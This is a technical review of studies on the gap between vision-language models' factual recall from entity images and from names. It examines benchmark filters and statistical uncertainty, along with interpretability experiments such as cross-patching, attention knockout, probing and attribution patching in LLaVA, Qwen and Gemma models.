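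The naming filter removes most of the dataset. LLaVA-1.5-7B could name only 6% of the entities and Qwen2-VL about 20%, so each row of the table describes a different and rather select group, and comparisons within a row are much safer than those between rows. The filter also changes the mix of entity types. Logos are under 4% of PopVQA but 37% of the entities LLaVA-1.5-7B could name, probably because many logos contain the brand's name. The model still lost 16 points on logos when they were shown instead of named.

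Qwen2-VL's loss was small on average but varied widely by entity type. When shown the entity instead of its name, the model lost 12.5 points on celebrities and 1.5 on landmarks but gained 16.8 on paintings. Cohen and colleagues suggest that seeing a painting allows better-informed guesses. Without the paintings, the average loss would have been about 7 points instead of 4.

When a question asked for the spouse, parent, sibling or child of the person in a picture, a common mistake was to name the pictured person instead. In those cases the model had evidently completed the first hop, from picture to person, but not the second, from person to relative.

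### Questions the model can already answer

Ashok and colleagues found a larger loss in tests of three versions of LLaVA, two of InstructBLIP, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Average accuracy was 84.70% with the name and 42.05% with only the picture. The name condition also included an uninformative image, so the models received an image in both conditions. Apart from the landmarks, the entities were mostly kinds of things, such as beetles, trains and baklava, rather than individuals.

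The score with the name is far higher than on PopVQA, mainly because this test includes only questions that the VLM had already answered correctly with both the picture and the name. Suppose a model can answer 450 of 1,000 questions that name the entity. It would score 45% on PopVQA. The stricter filter would first remove most of the other 550 questions, so the model would score close to 100%. The actual average was lower because some answers changed when a meaningless image replaced the real one.

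This filter keeps only questions that the model answers correctly when the entity is named, so it suits measuring how often the model can recall a known fact from a picture. But it also favours the name condition over the picture condition. A question that the model answers only some of the time is included only if the model happens to succeed with the name, and the name condition then repeats almost the same prompt. Removing questions that a VLM could answer from a meaningless image also increases the relative loss, because many of them would have counted as successes in both conditions.

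Ashok and colleagues report a 58.95% decline. They seem to measure it from the 100% score that the filter guarantees when the model has both picture and name, but 100 minus 42.05 is 57.95, so there is probably an error somewhere. Relative to the score with the name alone, the loss is 50%.

The average also includes sums with pictures of handwritten digits, such as "the digit in the image + 17 =", which involve no stored facts about an entity. Accuracy on these fell from 98.66% to 31.28% when the digit was shown instead of named, the largest drop of any dataset. If the four datasets have about equal weight in the average, accuracy without the digits would be roughly 80% with names and 46% with pictures, a relative loss of 43%.

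The models could identify each digit and could do the sum when the digit was in the text, but they mostly failed when they had to do both at once. Some of what these benchmarks count as lost factual recall therefore probably comes from the general difficulty of chaining two steps.

Under the lenient scoring rule, a response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered both scores, to 52.87% and 23.85%, but the relative loss was about the same, at 55%.

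### Fourteen models and their backbones

Venhoff and colleagues tested more models than either of the other studies did. They took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a pool of 15,000 questions about the entities in them. Each VLM first had to name the entity, and they discarded the question if the model got the name wrong. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions.

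Without written reasoning, 11 of 14 VLMs recalled facts less accurately when the entity was shown in a picture instead of named. For adapter-based and cross-attention VLMs, the text-only backbone answered the questions that named the entity. For native models, the same network answered both versions.

| Models | Design | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
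| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 11 | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-NEXT-8B, LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41–44% | 23–28% | 16–18 | 36.4–43.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 5 | 12.2% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 12 | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 2 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | gain of 4 | gain of 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 5 | 13.9% |
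| GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66–77% | 63–73% | 3–4 | 4.5–5.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | Native | 40%, 46% | 40%, 46% | 0 | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-Large lose almost the same number of points, 11 and 12, but the relative loss is twice as large for LLaVA because it could answer far fewer questions when the entity was named. The loss in points measures how many more answers will be wrong when a user supplies a picture instead of a name. Relative loss is closer to the share of known facts that the model can't recall from the picture. It underestimates that share if the model answers some questions correctly from the picture but not from the name, and otherwise equals it.

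Relative loss is also more useful for comparing benchmarks of different difficulty. LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 11 points here and 18 on PopVQA, but the relative losses are close, at 36.7% and 39%. For older adapter-based models, relative losses are fairly consistent across the three benchmarks. These models lose roughly a third to a half of the answers they could give when the entity was named.

### Forgetting and chance

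Comparing a VLM with its original backbone mixes two effects. Write T for accuracy with the name and I for accuracy with the image:

T(backbone) − I(VLM) = [T(backbone) − T(VLM)] + [T(VLM) − I(VLM)]

Only the second bracket is the recall gap within the VLM. The first is the knowledge the language model lost during visual training, and it is negative if the model gained knowledge. For the adapter-based and cross-attention models, Venhoff and colleagues report only the total.

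For LLaVA-1.5-7B, PopVQA measures the second bracket directly and finds a similar relative loss, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main explanation for that model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53% with pictures and its backbone scored 49% with names, but this doesn't show that pictures work as well as names. Training on trillions of multimodal tokens may have taught the VLM facts that the backbone lacks, which would hide a gap. Testing this would require giving the VLM itself the questions with names.

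The test format could also matter. Both networks had to reply in a structured format with an answer of no more than five words, and one may follow such instructions better than the other.

Some of the reported losses are small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28% and its backbone 30%, each on 1,000 questions. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

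√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1000 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 1000) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either side, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6.

This is probably too pessimistic, because both networks answered the same questions and would tend to get the same ones wrong. If exactly one of them was right on 20% of the questions, the standard error would be 1.4 points, so chance could still explain the 2-point loss.

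By the independent calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3-point loss and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 4-point gain are also less than two standard errors from zero. The changes for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick are about two standard errors from zero. The four LLaVA models and Pixtral-Large each lost between 11 and 18 points, more than five standard errors. The evidence for a gap is strong in those five models, but the count of 11 out of 14 shouldn't be given much weight.

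### Visible answers and wrong names

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without knowing who is in it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an athlete in a French national team uniform, which makes "French" a good guess for the athlete's native language. They removed questions about visible properties such as eye colour, but they acknowledge that clues like the uniform remain. These clues raise the score with pictures and make the recall gap look smaller than it is. Misleading clues, such as a player's shirt worn by a fan, make the gap look larger.

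Ashok and colleagues tested with a meaningless image, which identifies questions that the model can guess from the wording. This test doesn't detect guesses based on visual clues such as the athlete's French uniform, because it removes the clue along with the athlete. A better control, which none of the three benchmarks included, would show a different person in the same uniform and check whether the answer stays the same.

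Naming filters can reject correct names. Pixtral-12B failed the naming test on about 24% of examples, and Venhoff and colleagues read 100 of these failures. In some, the model had given the right name in a slightly different form. In others, it confused one ship with another or named a Wisconsin county instead of the town. Venhoff and colleagues describe mismatched paraphrases both as one of the most frequent causes and as infrequent, so it is hard to tell how many correct names the filter rejected. They saw no bias towards any particular kind of subject. If so, the wrong rejections mostly just reduce the amount of usable data.

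Wrongly accepting an entity is worse, because a later failure to recognise it then counts as a failure of recall. A model may name an entity correctly when asked for the name directly, perhaps partly by guessing, but fail to identify it when asked about its history. Whether that is a failure of recognition or of recall is partly a matter of definition, but the filter shows only that the model can produce the name when asked.

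### Measurements from 2026

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on PopVQA. They dropped yes/no and either/or questions, along with any question that at least one of the models could answer from a blank white image in place of the original. This left 4,863 of the 6,300 sampled questions. They tested recognition separately, with yes/no questions such as "Is this Mukden Palace?" rather than by asking for a name. A model passed if it answered yes to the true name and no to the names of three other entities of the same type.

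Depending on the model, models got 14.4% to 21.0% of the questions wrong with the picture but right once the question named the entity, even though they had passed the recognition test. They got another 36.8% to 37.7% wrong even with the name, so missing knowledge caused more errors on these questions than failed recall. On questions about plant and animal species, failed recall accounted for 13.0% to 21.3%.

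For Gemma-3-12B, this seems at first to conflict with the zero gap in the 14-model benchmark. Gemma answered 34.9% of the PopVQA questions correctly from the picture after passing the recognition test. If it answered at least another 14.4% correctly only when given the name, then with the picture it missed at least 29% of the facts it could recall about entities it recognised.

The results may differ partly because the two studies count differently. The 14-model benchmark reports a net difference, so a question the model gets right only from the picture cancels one it gets right only from the name. Vo and colleagues count failures in one direction. They also give the model a second attempt at every question it got wrong, so any instability in its answers adds to the total. A yes/no test is also easier to pass than a request for a name. A model answering at random would pass one time in sixteen,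 and a model could reject three random mammals without being able to name the fourth. Vo and colleagues' figures are therefore better read as an upper estimate of failed recall than as a net gap.

Studies that don't filter for recognition find larger differences. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 1,090 cultural concepts, such as regional dishes and musical instruments. Replacing a concept's name with a picture lowered scores by about 8 to 28 percentage points. GPT-5.2 lost the most, falling from 67.7% to 40.2%, and larger open models tended to lose more points than smaller ones in the same family.

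GPT-5.2, the best model, does not necessarily have the worst recall from images. It identified only 44.6% of the concepts from their pictures, so naming failures probably explain much of its loss. It also started from the highest score, so it had the most points to lose, and its relative loss of 41% is lower than the 48% of InternVL3.5-38B, which fell from 38.9% to 20.1%. Nikandrou and colleagues also removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without an image, which probably lowers its score with pictures more than it lowers the other models' scores.

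The widest recent comparison, *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), measures a related but less specific effect. It replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with an average of between four and five replacements per question. All 42 models tested did worse, with losses ranging from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason in writing lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

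Most of these questions don't ask for a fact about a pictured entity, but two of the controls help explain the loss. When Hua and colleagues added plain white images to the intact text, accuracy changed by at most one point, so a longer input can't explain the loss. When they replaced each word with a picture of the written word, the loss was much smaller than with natural pictures. The difficulty therefore seems to come mostly from recognising what a picture shows, at least in this benchmark.

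Results for the Qwen3.5 series point the same way, though one of them is weak. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 6% and 11% of the questions on two difficult benchmarks when shown a photograph of the entity, compared with 8% and 14% when given its name. With 500 questions per benchmark, either difference could be due to chance. The model could name only 35% and 47% of the entities from their photographs, yet its accuracy with photographs was roughly three quarters of its accuracy with names, so some of its correct answers may well have come from visible clues or guesses.

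Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four newer models that reason in writing before they answer (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B). They used ViQuAE, a set of 1,257 questions that each require knowledge about a pictured entity. Another language model judged from each wrong answer and its reasoning whether the tested model had identified the right entity. On average, 76.3% of the errors involved the wrong entity, and the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly when given the name. In about 65% of all errors, therefore, the model had misidentified the entity but could recall the fact when given the name.

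In the remaining 23.7% of errors, the model identified the entity correctly but still gave the wrong answer. Min and colleagues don't report how many of these questions it could have answered from the name, so failed recall accounts for at most 23.7% of these models' errors. That limit is fairly low, perhaps because a model that reasons in writing can write the entity's name before recalling the fact.

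The strictest design tests only entities that the model can name, uses the same network in both conditions and excludes guessable questions. None of these 2026 studies applies it to the strongest current systems. The large losses in LLaVA models are well established, and Vo and colleagues show that some open models from 2024 and 2025 still fail to recall facts about entities they can recognise. For the newest models, the evidence is mostly about failures to identify the entity.

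## When the network recognises the entity in the image

Two explanations of the recall gap depend on timing. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the network uses so many layers to identify the entity in the image that too few remain to retrieve a fact about it. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that an entity representation forms only after the early MLP sublayers have run, in which case the number of layers left hardly matters.

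To test either explanation, researchers have to find out when the network recognises the entity, but "recognition" can mean several things. It can mean that the image tokens contain enough information to identify the entity, that this information has moved to the question tokens or to the last position (where the answer forms), or that the network is using it to retrieve a fact. These can happen at different layers, and most experiments detect only one of them.

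### Swapping the picture partway through

Cohen and colleagues call their main timing experiment cross-patching. Suppose the model runs once on a picture of LeBron James and once on the Spotify logo, and both prompts ask it to identify the subject. At some layer l, the researchers replace all the image-token activations in the LeBron James run with those from the Spotify run, then let the model finish. The text positions therefore receive information from the LeBron James picture before layer l and from the Spotify logo afterwards. If the model answers "Spotify", the later information determined the answer, whereas if it answers "LeBron James", the text positions already contained the information needed to identify him.

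They did this with three 32-layer models, using only entities that each model could name. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer switched abruptly from the injected entity to the original one at about layer 20. In LLaVA-MORE-8B, the switch came at about layer 17 with a SigLIP vision encoder, and more gradually, at about layer 24, with a CLIP encoder. When the two entities were of different types, such as a person and a logo, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the injected entity in every case up to layer 14. From about layer 25, patching had no effect.

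The experiment shows when the text positions finish reading the information they use from the image tokens, but not when the image tokens first contained the entity's identity. Even if the identity had been there from layer 0, patching in Spotify at layer 14 would still change the answer, because the text positions don't read the information that determines the answer until later. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the crossover as only an upper bound on the layer at which the model identifies the entity.

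Even the upper bound assumes that the image tokens pass on an identity. They might instead pass on visual features, such as the shape of a face, that later layers turn into a name at the text positions. Recognition would then come after the crossover.

A late crossover also happens with written names. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) describes a similar experiment on text-only recall, using 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities. Replacing the activation at the entity's token with the one from the other prompt transferred the other entity's identity in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2% to 4% in the late layers. Replacing the activation at the last token transferred it in about 2.4% of cases in the early layers and 88% to 97% in the late layers.

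This late crossover is expected if attention normally collects information about the subject in the upper layers, as *Relation Before Entity* and the earlier work by Geva and colleagues both indicate. It can't mean that the model lacked the entity's identity until late, because a written name is in the input from the beginning. The late crossover for pictures therefore can't explain the recall gap by itself. The content that attention collects may differ between names and pictures. By the upper layers, a name's last token should already hold many facts about the entity. If the image tokens hold only an identity, the model still has to find the fact in the remaining layers.

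### Holding the image tokens still

To find out whether the identity was available earlier, Cohen and colleagues stopped the backbone from processing the image tokens any further. They chose a source layer s and kept the activation at every image position i fixed until about layer 20:

h_i(l) = h_i(s) for all layers l from s to about 20

The text positions could still attend to the image, but they read the same vectors at each of these layers. If the model still names the entity, the vectors from layer s must already have held enough information to identify it.

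With s = 0, the image tokens stay essentially as the projector produced them. LLaVA-MORE-8B still named almost 50% of the entities with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with the CLIP encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 4 to 10 more layers of image processing to reach the same level as the other two, and caught up when freezing began at layer 13. It named more entities with each additional layer of processing.

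LLaVA-1.5-7B also uses a CLIP encoder, so the encoder can't be the only reason it was slower than the CLIP version of LLaVA-MORE. The two have different language models and projectors, and either could affect how readily the language model uses the encoder's output.

Failure in this experiment is much less informative than success, because an early image token might contain the identity in a form that attention at layer 18 can't use. Those heads normally receive vectors that have been through 17 more layers. The percentages are therefore closer to a minimum for how often early image tokens contain the identity.

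One reason to be cautious about the successes as well is that the freeze ends at about layer 20, but the crossover in the CLIP version of LLaVA-MORE comes at about layer 24. That model has a few layers after the freeze in which it can process the image tokens and still read from them, so some entities may become identifiable only then. This is less of a concern for the SigLIP version, whose crossover is at layer 17.

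The other problem is that the model may be able to name a brand just by reading its logo. Logos made up 43% of the entities that the CLIP version could name and 36% for the SigLIP version. Cohen and colleagues don't separate the types of entity in this experiment, so the figures for faces and landmarks could be lower. Logos don't explain why the SigLIP version did better, though, since it had the smaller share.

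Later studies found that much of the backbone's processing of image tokens is unnecessary for general visual tasks. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) combined image tokens from an earlier layer with text tokens from a later one, then ran the remaining layers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions kept nearly the same meaning however far apart the two layers were, and LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B behaved similarly. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that skipping the first six layers of image processing preserved or slightly improved general performance.

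This evidence is weaker for named entities. A caption can keep most of its meaning when "LeBron James" becomes "a basketball player". Once information has stopped flowing from the image to the text positions, swapping in earlier image tokens would have no effect, whatever those tokens contained.

In the examples in *Encoded but Unused*, the logit lens decodes image tokens to "hat" and "bowl" in the earliest layers, but to "plate" only from the middle layers. A single network therefore seems unlikely to recognise all entities at the same layer.

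### Blocking attention to the image

Cohen and colleagues also tested timing with attention knockout at the text positions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They blocked attention to the image from a given layer to the end of the network. Blocking the last third of the layers had little effect, but blocking the last half or more made naming collapse. The steepest change was between layers 15 and 20, which agrees well with the crossover at layer 20.

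Blocking from the first layer upwards had a more gradual effect. With a picture of LeBron James, the model still named him when it could not attend to the image until after layer 10. With layers up to 19 blocked, it described a man holding a basketball. With layers up to 22 blocked, it named him again, and with layers up to 29 blocked, it called him "Mike". With a picture of Donald Trump, the model named him through the first four steps of blocking, but at the fifth it described only a public speaker or politician in a suit.

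The Trump example seems to conflict with the cross-patching result, in which what the text positions read before layer 14 did not affect the final name. This may be because text positions in cross-patching still read a real picture in the early layers, although it is the wrong one. With knockout they read no picture at all, and their attention is spread over the remaining tokens. Early reading might convey that there is a picture of a person, while the person's identity arrives later, but neither experiment tests this directly.

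Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, used knockout on a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They had it describe 80 photographs of everyday scenes, and used another language model to check whether the objects in the original description also appeared in the description generated after the intervention. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of original objects that were still mentioned with the share of objects in the new description that were in the original.

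Blocking attention to the image after layer 40 hardly changed the descriptions. Allowing it only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, gave F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.81. An F1 of about 0.8 is close to the maximum here, because the judge doesn't always identify objects consistently.

Transfer therefore seems to finish about halfway through InternVL2-76B but nearly two thirds of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B. The tasks may explain some of this difference, since listing the objects in a scene may take less processing than naming a person. But the comparison suggests that we shouldn't assume the crossover happens as late in other VLMs as it does in LLaVA.

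### Whether the identity passes through the question

The experiments so far treat all text positions as one group. Information could go straight from the image tokens to the last position, or first move to the words of the question. A researcher trying to time recognition by looking only at the question might miss an identity that never passes through it.

Kaduri and colleagues found a good deal of visual information in the model's representation of the question. When they blocked attention from the generated words to the image at every layer, the descriptions still had an F1 of 0.4, so the words "describe the image" must have carried information about the scene. When they instead blocked attention from the question to the image, F1 fell to zero and the model replied that it had no access to an image.

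Some of this information concerned identity. In another test, the researchers kept only the activations of the "describe the image" prompt and used them to answer yes/no questions about the picture. Accuracy was 70% on questions about celebrities, compared with 83% for the model with full access to the image. For landmarks, it was 65% compared with 90%. Guessing would give about 50%. Some information about identity therefore apparently moves into the prompt's activations, even though the prompt doesn't mention who or what is in the picture. This information may be fairly rough, since knowing a person's age and sex is often enough to reject a wrong name.

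Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about naming objects. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B the same question with two different pictures, x and x̃, whose correct answers were y and ỹ. They then copied activations from the x̃ run into the x run at one layer, and measured how far the output moved towards ỹ:

restoration = [P(ỹ | x, patched) − P(ỹ | x)] / [P(ỹ | x̃) − P(ỹ | x)]

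A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model became as likely to answer ỹ as if it had seen the other picture. When the model had to name an object in one word, patching the image tokens gave high scores through most of the network. Patching the words of the question had no effect at any layer. Even when the researchers replaced the question's activations in all layers at once, the answer still matched the picture in all 200 pairs of coloured shapes and in 97% of 61 pairs of photographs.

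For this task, the last position read the object's identity in the later layers, directly from the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and larger versions of Qwen3-VL. Their experiment is close to a replication of cross-patching on newer models, but with shapes and everyday objects instead of people and landmarks.

The route changed with the task and the prompt. For questions about where one object was relative to another, the information went through the question. Information for naming objects also began to take this route when the prompt listed the possible answers. Accuracy was about the same with and without the list, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change.

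Salazar and colleagues also found that when they disrupted the direct route, the models could use the route through the question instead and still answer correctly. A knockout may therefore show what a network can do without one of its parts, which isn't always what it normally does. For example, the F1 of 0.4 from Kaduri and colleagues shows that the question's activations can support a partial description, but not that the model relies on them to that extent in an ordinary run.

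### Probes on the question

Venhoff and colleagues based their claim of late recognition partly on linear probes. They took 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question for each picture, given the name of its class. They then ran each VLM on each picture and its question. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the question's tokens and trained a probe to predict the class from that average.

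In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they were accurate at every layer. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that Gemma and Qwen form robust entity representations immediately, while the LLaVA models form them too late for the early MLP sublayers to use.

But the probes read the question's tokens, which contain no information about the picture until attention moves it there. A low score at layer 5 could mean either that the network hasn't recognised the object or that the image tokens already identify it and the question's tokens haven't received that information yet. Like cross-patching, this experiment may detect the transfer of information instead of recognition.

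The freezing results partly support late transfer. LLaVA-MORE could still name many entities when its image tokens were frozen at layer 0, yet the probes on the question found little in its early layers. Both results make sense if the image tokens often contain the identity early and the question receives it late. The comparison is inexact because one experiment used famous entities and the other ImageNet classes.

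The questions could also reveal the answer. GPT-4.1 had access to the class when it wrote them, and a question about a breed's original purpose, for example, narrows the class down to dogs. A probe on the average of the question's tokens could learn such associations without any information from the picture. Venhoff and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to vary the type of question, which may reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. Training the same probes with blank pictures would have measured it directly.

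The words of the question are also available in LLaVA's early layers, so if they gave away the class, probes on those layers should have done well too. They did poorly, so leakage from the question is unlikely to explain most of the accuracy in Gemma and Qwen, unless those models represent the relevant words in a way that is much easier for a probe to use. The accuracy in Gemma and Qwen also shows that about 500 training pictures, or 10 per class, were enough to train a good probe when the signal was clear. Probes might have needed more pictures to detect a fainter signal in LLaVA's early layers.

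The probes show that information about the class reaches the question much sooner in Gemma and Qwen than in the LLaVA models. They don't show why, because the two groups differ in their vision encoders, language models and amount of visual training. They also don't show that Gemma and Qwen have an early representation like the one a name would produce. Features from a good vision encoder are often enough for a linear classifier to distinguish ImageNet classes. If attention in the first layer just copied an average of the image tokens to the question, a probe there could be accurate even though the language model had done almost nothing to recognise the object.

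### When the answer appears

Ashok and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last input token of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B and tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer. Because right and wrong answers can begin with the same word, they made the questions multiple choice, so that the first token would be an option letter that identified the answer.

When the model answered correctly, the letter began to gain probability earlier and ended with a higher probability than when it answered incorrectly. Most of the gain for correct answers came in layers 15 to 25. Answers that gained most of their probability after layer 25 were often wrong.

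This resembles the delay that Biran and colleagues found in two-hop text questions, but they decoded both the bridge entity and the answer, while Ashok and colleagues tracked only the answer. A late answer could result from late recognition, slow retrieval of the fact, or difficulty in matching it to one of the options. It could also reflect low confidence, since an unsure model may not favour any letter until the last few layers. The multiple-choice format may also affect the route the information takes, given what Salazar and colleagues found when they listed possible answers.

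Ashok and colleagues also compared the last token's activations when the model was given only the picture with its activations when the model was given both the picture and the name. The two sets were more similar for questions the model answered correctly from the picture, and the difference between correct and incorrect cases grew steadily through the layers. Ashok and colleagues suggest that recall fails when the internal state lacks the information needed to trigger it.

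That is plausible, but the similarity in the final layers is weak evidence for it. Those layers largely encode the token the model is about to produce, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly from both the picture and the name. The two answers would therefore usually be the same, which alone would make the activations more similar. The differences in earlier layers are more interesting, though they don't show what information is missing.

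### Identity present, moved and used

Vo and colleagues trained probes at the image and at the end of the prompt in Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. One set predicted whether the model would pass a recognition test for the entity. Another predicted whether a model that had passed would answer the factual question correctly.

The activation at the last image token was the best predictor of recognition on average, scoring 86.7 on a measure where random guessing scored 74.5. The best probe at the end of the prompt scored 80.1. The last eight tokens of the prompt were better than the image token at predicting a correct answer, scoring 62.7 compared with 36.0 for the image token and 29.6 for guessing.

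These results fit the idea that an identity can be present in the image tokens without the network using it to answer. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the image token, which comes before the question and so can hardly predict whether the model will answer that particular question correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the four models, was an exception to the average. Its image token predicted recognition no better than guessing, while the end of the prompt did somewhat better. Because the probes combined activations from several middle and late layers, they can't show when the identity became available.

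For the LLaVA models, the evidence for late transfer is much stronger than the evidence for late recognition. Cross-patching and knockout both indicate that the transfer of information from the image tokens to the text positions finishes somewhere after the middle of the network. Freezing shows that, in LLaVA-MORE, the image tokens often contain enough information to name the entity much earlier. The case for late recognition is strongest for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which needed more processing of the image tokens before it could name as many entities. However, its image tokens may already have held the identity in early layers, in a form that later layers couldn't use.

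Late transfer of the entity's identity would be a problem if the network could look up the fact only afterwards. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the transfer finishes at about layer 20, and in the closely related LLaVA-Vicuna-7B correct answers gain most of their probability between layers 15 and 25. So either the image tokens had already collected facts about the entity, or the model has to retrieve the fact within a few layers of receiving the identity. Early recognition alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Cohen and colleagues found that the recall gap was no smaller for entities that LLaVA-MORE could identify early.

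## Whether images reach the pathway that retrieves stored facts

When a question names an entity, a text model starts retrieving facts about it in the first few layers, where MLP sublayers add information about the entity to the vector at the name's last token. Vision-language models often fail to recall the same facts when shown a picture of the entity, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

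### Competing explanations of the recall gap

Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA-style models form a representation of the entity in an image too late to retrieve facts about it, because the image tokens have already passed through the early MLP sublayers that would have done so. If they are right, adding layers at the end of the network would help only if those layers stored the same facts.

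Cohen and colleagues instead attribute the accuracy loss to too few layers remaining to retrieve the fact once the network has identified the entity. They point out that LLaVA-1.6-34B, a deeper model, lost less accuracy than the smaller LLaVA models. The 14-model benchmark gives this explanation little support, since LLaVA-1.5-13B (40 layers) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) had almost identical relative losses. But that doesn't refute it, because a deeper network may also use more layers to identify the entity.

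Both explanations go back to the work of Biran and colleagues on two-hop questions in text.

Cohen and colleagues also raise the possibility that image tokens contain the entity's identity early, but attention passes it to the question too late. However, *Relation Before Entity* reports that the identity of a written name also reaches the end of the prompt late. Late transfer should therefore damage recall only if the MLP sublayers don't add facts at the image tokens the way they do at a written name.

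Another possible explanation is that image tokens contain the entity's identity from an early layer, but in a form that the MLP sublayers never learned to respond to. Venhoff and colleagues don't clearly separate this explanation from lateness, though in an appendix they attribute the loss to "fundamental adapter misalignment rather than insufficient computational depth alone". If the problem is form, a better projector might fix it without giving the network more layers in which to recognise the entity.

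### Locating the sublayers that matter

To compare recall from names and from pictures, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching on 100 questions that each network had answered correctly. They began by damaging the input. Let S be the set of positions that identify the entity, which means the name's tokens in a text prompt and all the image tokens in a visual one. They added random noise to the input vectors at those positions:

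H_S(0) ← H_S(0) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, ασ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the input vectors at those positions across the examples, and α is a multiplier chosen for each model. They then ran the network with and without the noise and used the KL divergence to measure how far the noise shifted its prediction of the next token:

L = Σ_w p_clean(w) · log[p_clean(w) / p_corr(w)]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. L is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

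For every attention and MLP sublayer, they recorded the output in both runs and computed G, the gradient of L with respect to the output in the noisy run. The sublayer's score at token t is

score(t) = |Σ_d G(t,d) · [H_clean(t,d) − H_corr(t,d)]|

where d runs over the entries of the vector. The sum inside the bars estimates how much L would change if the researchers restored the sublayer's clean output at that token. They averaged the scores over the 100 questions and combined them into groups for the entity or image tokens, the question and the last position.

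In every text backbone, scores were high in early MLP and attention sublayers at the entity's name and in middle-to-late sublayers at the last position. When the models received a picture instead of a name, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE had high scores only in the middle-to-late sublayers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had high scores at both sites.

This is good evidence that the LLaVA models process pictures differently from names, but the scores come only from questions that the models answered correctly. Since the early site is missing even when a LLaVA model succeeds with a picture, the model must have reached the answer by some other route, perhaps through facts stored in later layers or through visual clues. The pattern could be different for questions that the models got wrong.

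The early site in Gemma and Qwen is also ambiguous. The researchers added noise to the image tokens, which the early sublayers are the first to process. If those sublayers only help the network recognise the Eiffel Tower, restoring them would still bring back the right answer, even if the network retrieved its facts elsewhere. Repeating the procedure with a prompt that asks only for the entity's name could test this. If the early site were just as strong, recognition would be enough to explain it.

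Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect. A high score means only that restoring a sublayer's output should change the prediction a lot.

### How much noise to add

Venhoff and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to 10 and chose the one that brought the KL divergence closest to 2. They found that this divergence was enough to make the model answer wrongly without ruining its output. Gemma-3-12B needed a multiplier of 1 for names and 2 for pictures. The text model Qwen2.5-7B needed 2, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed 6 for pictures. The team used 1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where anything above 2 caused numerical errors, and 2 for the other two LLaVA models.

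Matching the damage to the output is reasonable, but it makes the scores harder to compare. Each score multiplies a gradient by the difference between clean and noisy activations. More noise makes that difference larger, especially in early layers at the noisy positions, and makes the straight-line approximation less reliable. The sixfold noise may therefore partly explain Qwen's early site for pictures. It can't explain the whole contrast, because Gemma and two of the LLaVA models used the same multiplier for pictures, and of these three only Gemma had the early site.

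*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a fixed noise level of three standard deviations to all image tokens in four families of VLM, then restores one component at a time rather than estimating the effect. However, the study is about models reporting objects that aren't there, so its results don't establish where factual recall happens.

Another difficulty is that an image covers hundreds of positions. If information about an entity is spread among them, each may contribute too little to stand out. Gemma and Qwen also use many positions per image, so this alone doesn't explain why LLaVA lacks the early site, but LLaVA might spread the information more thinly.

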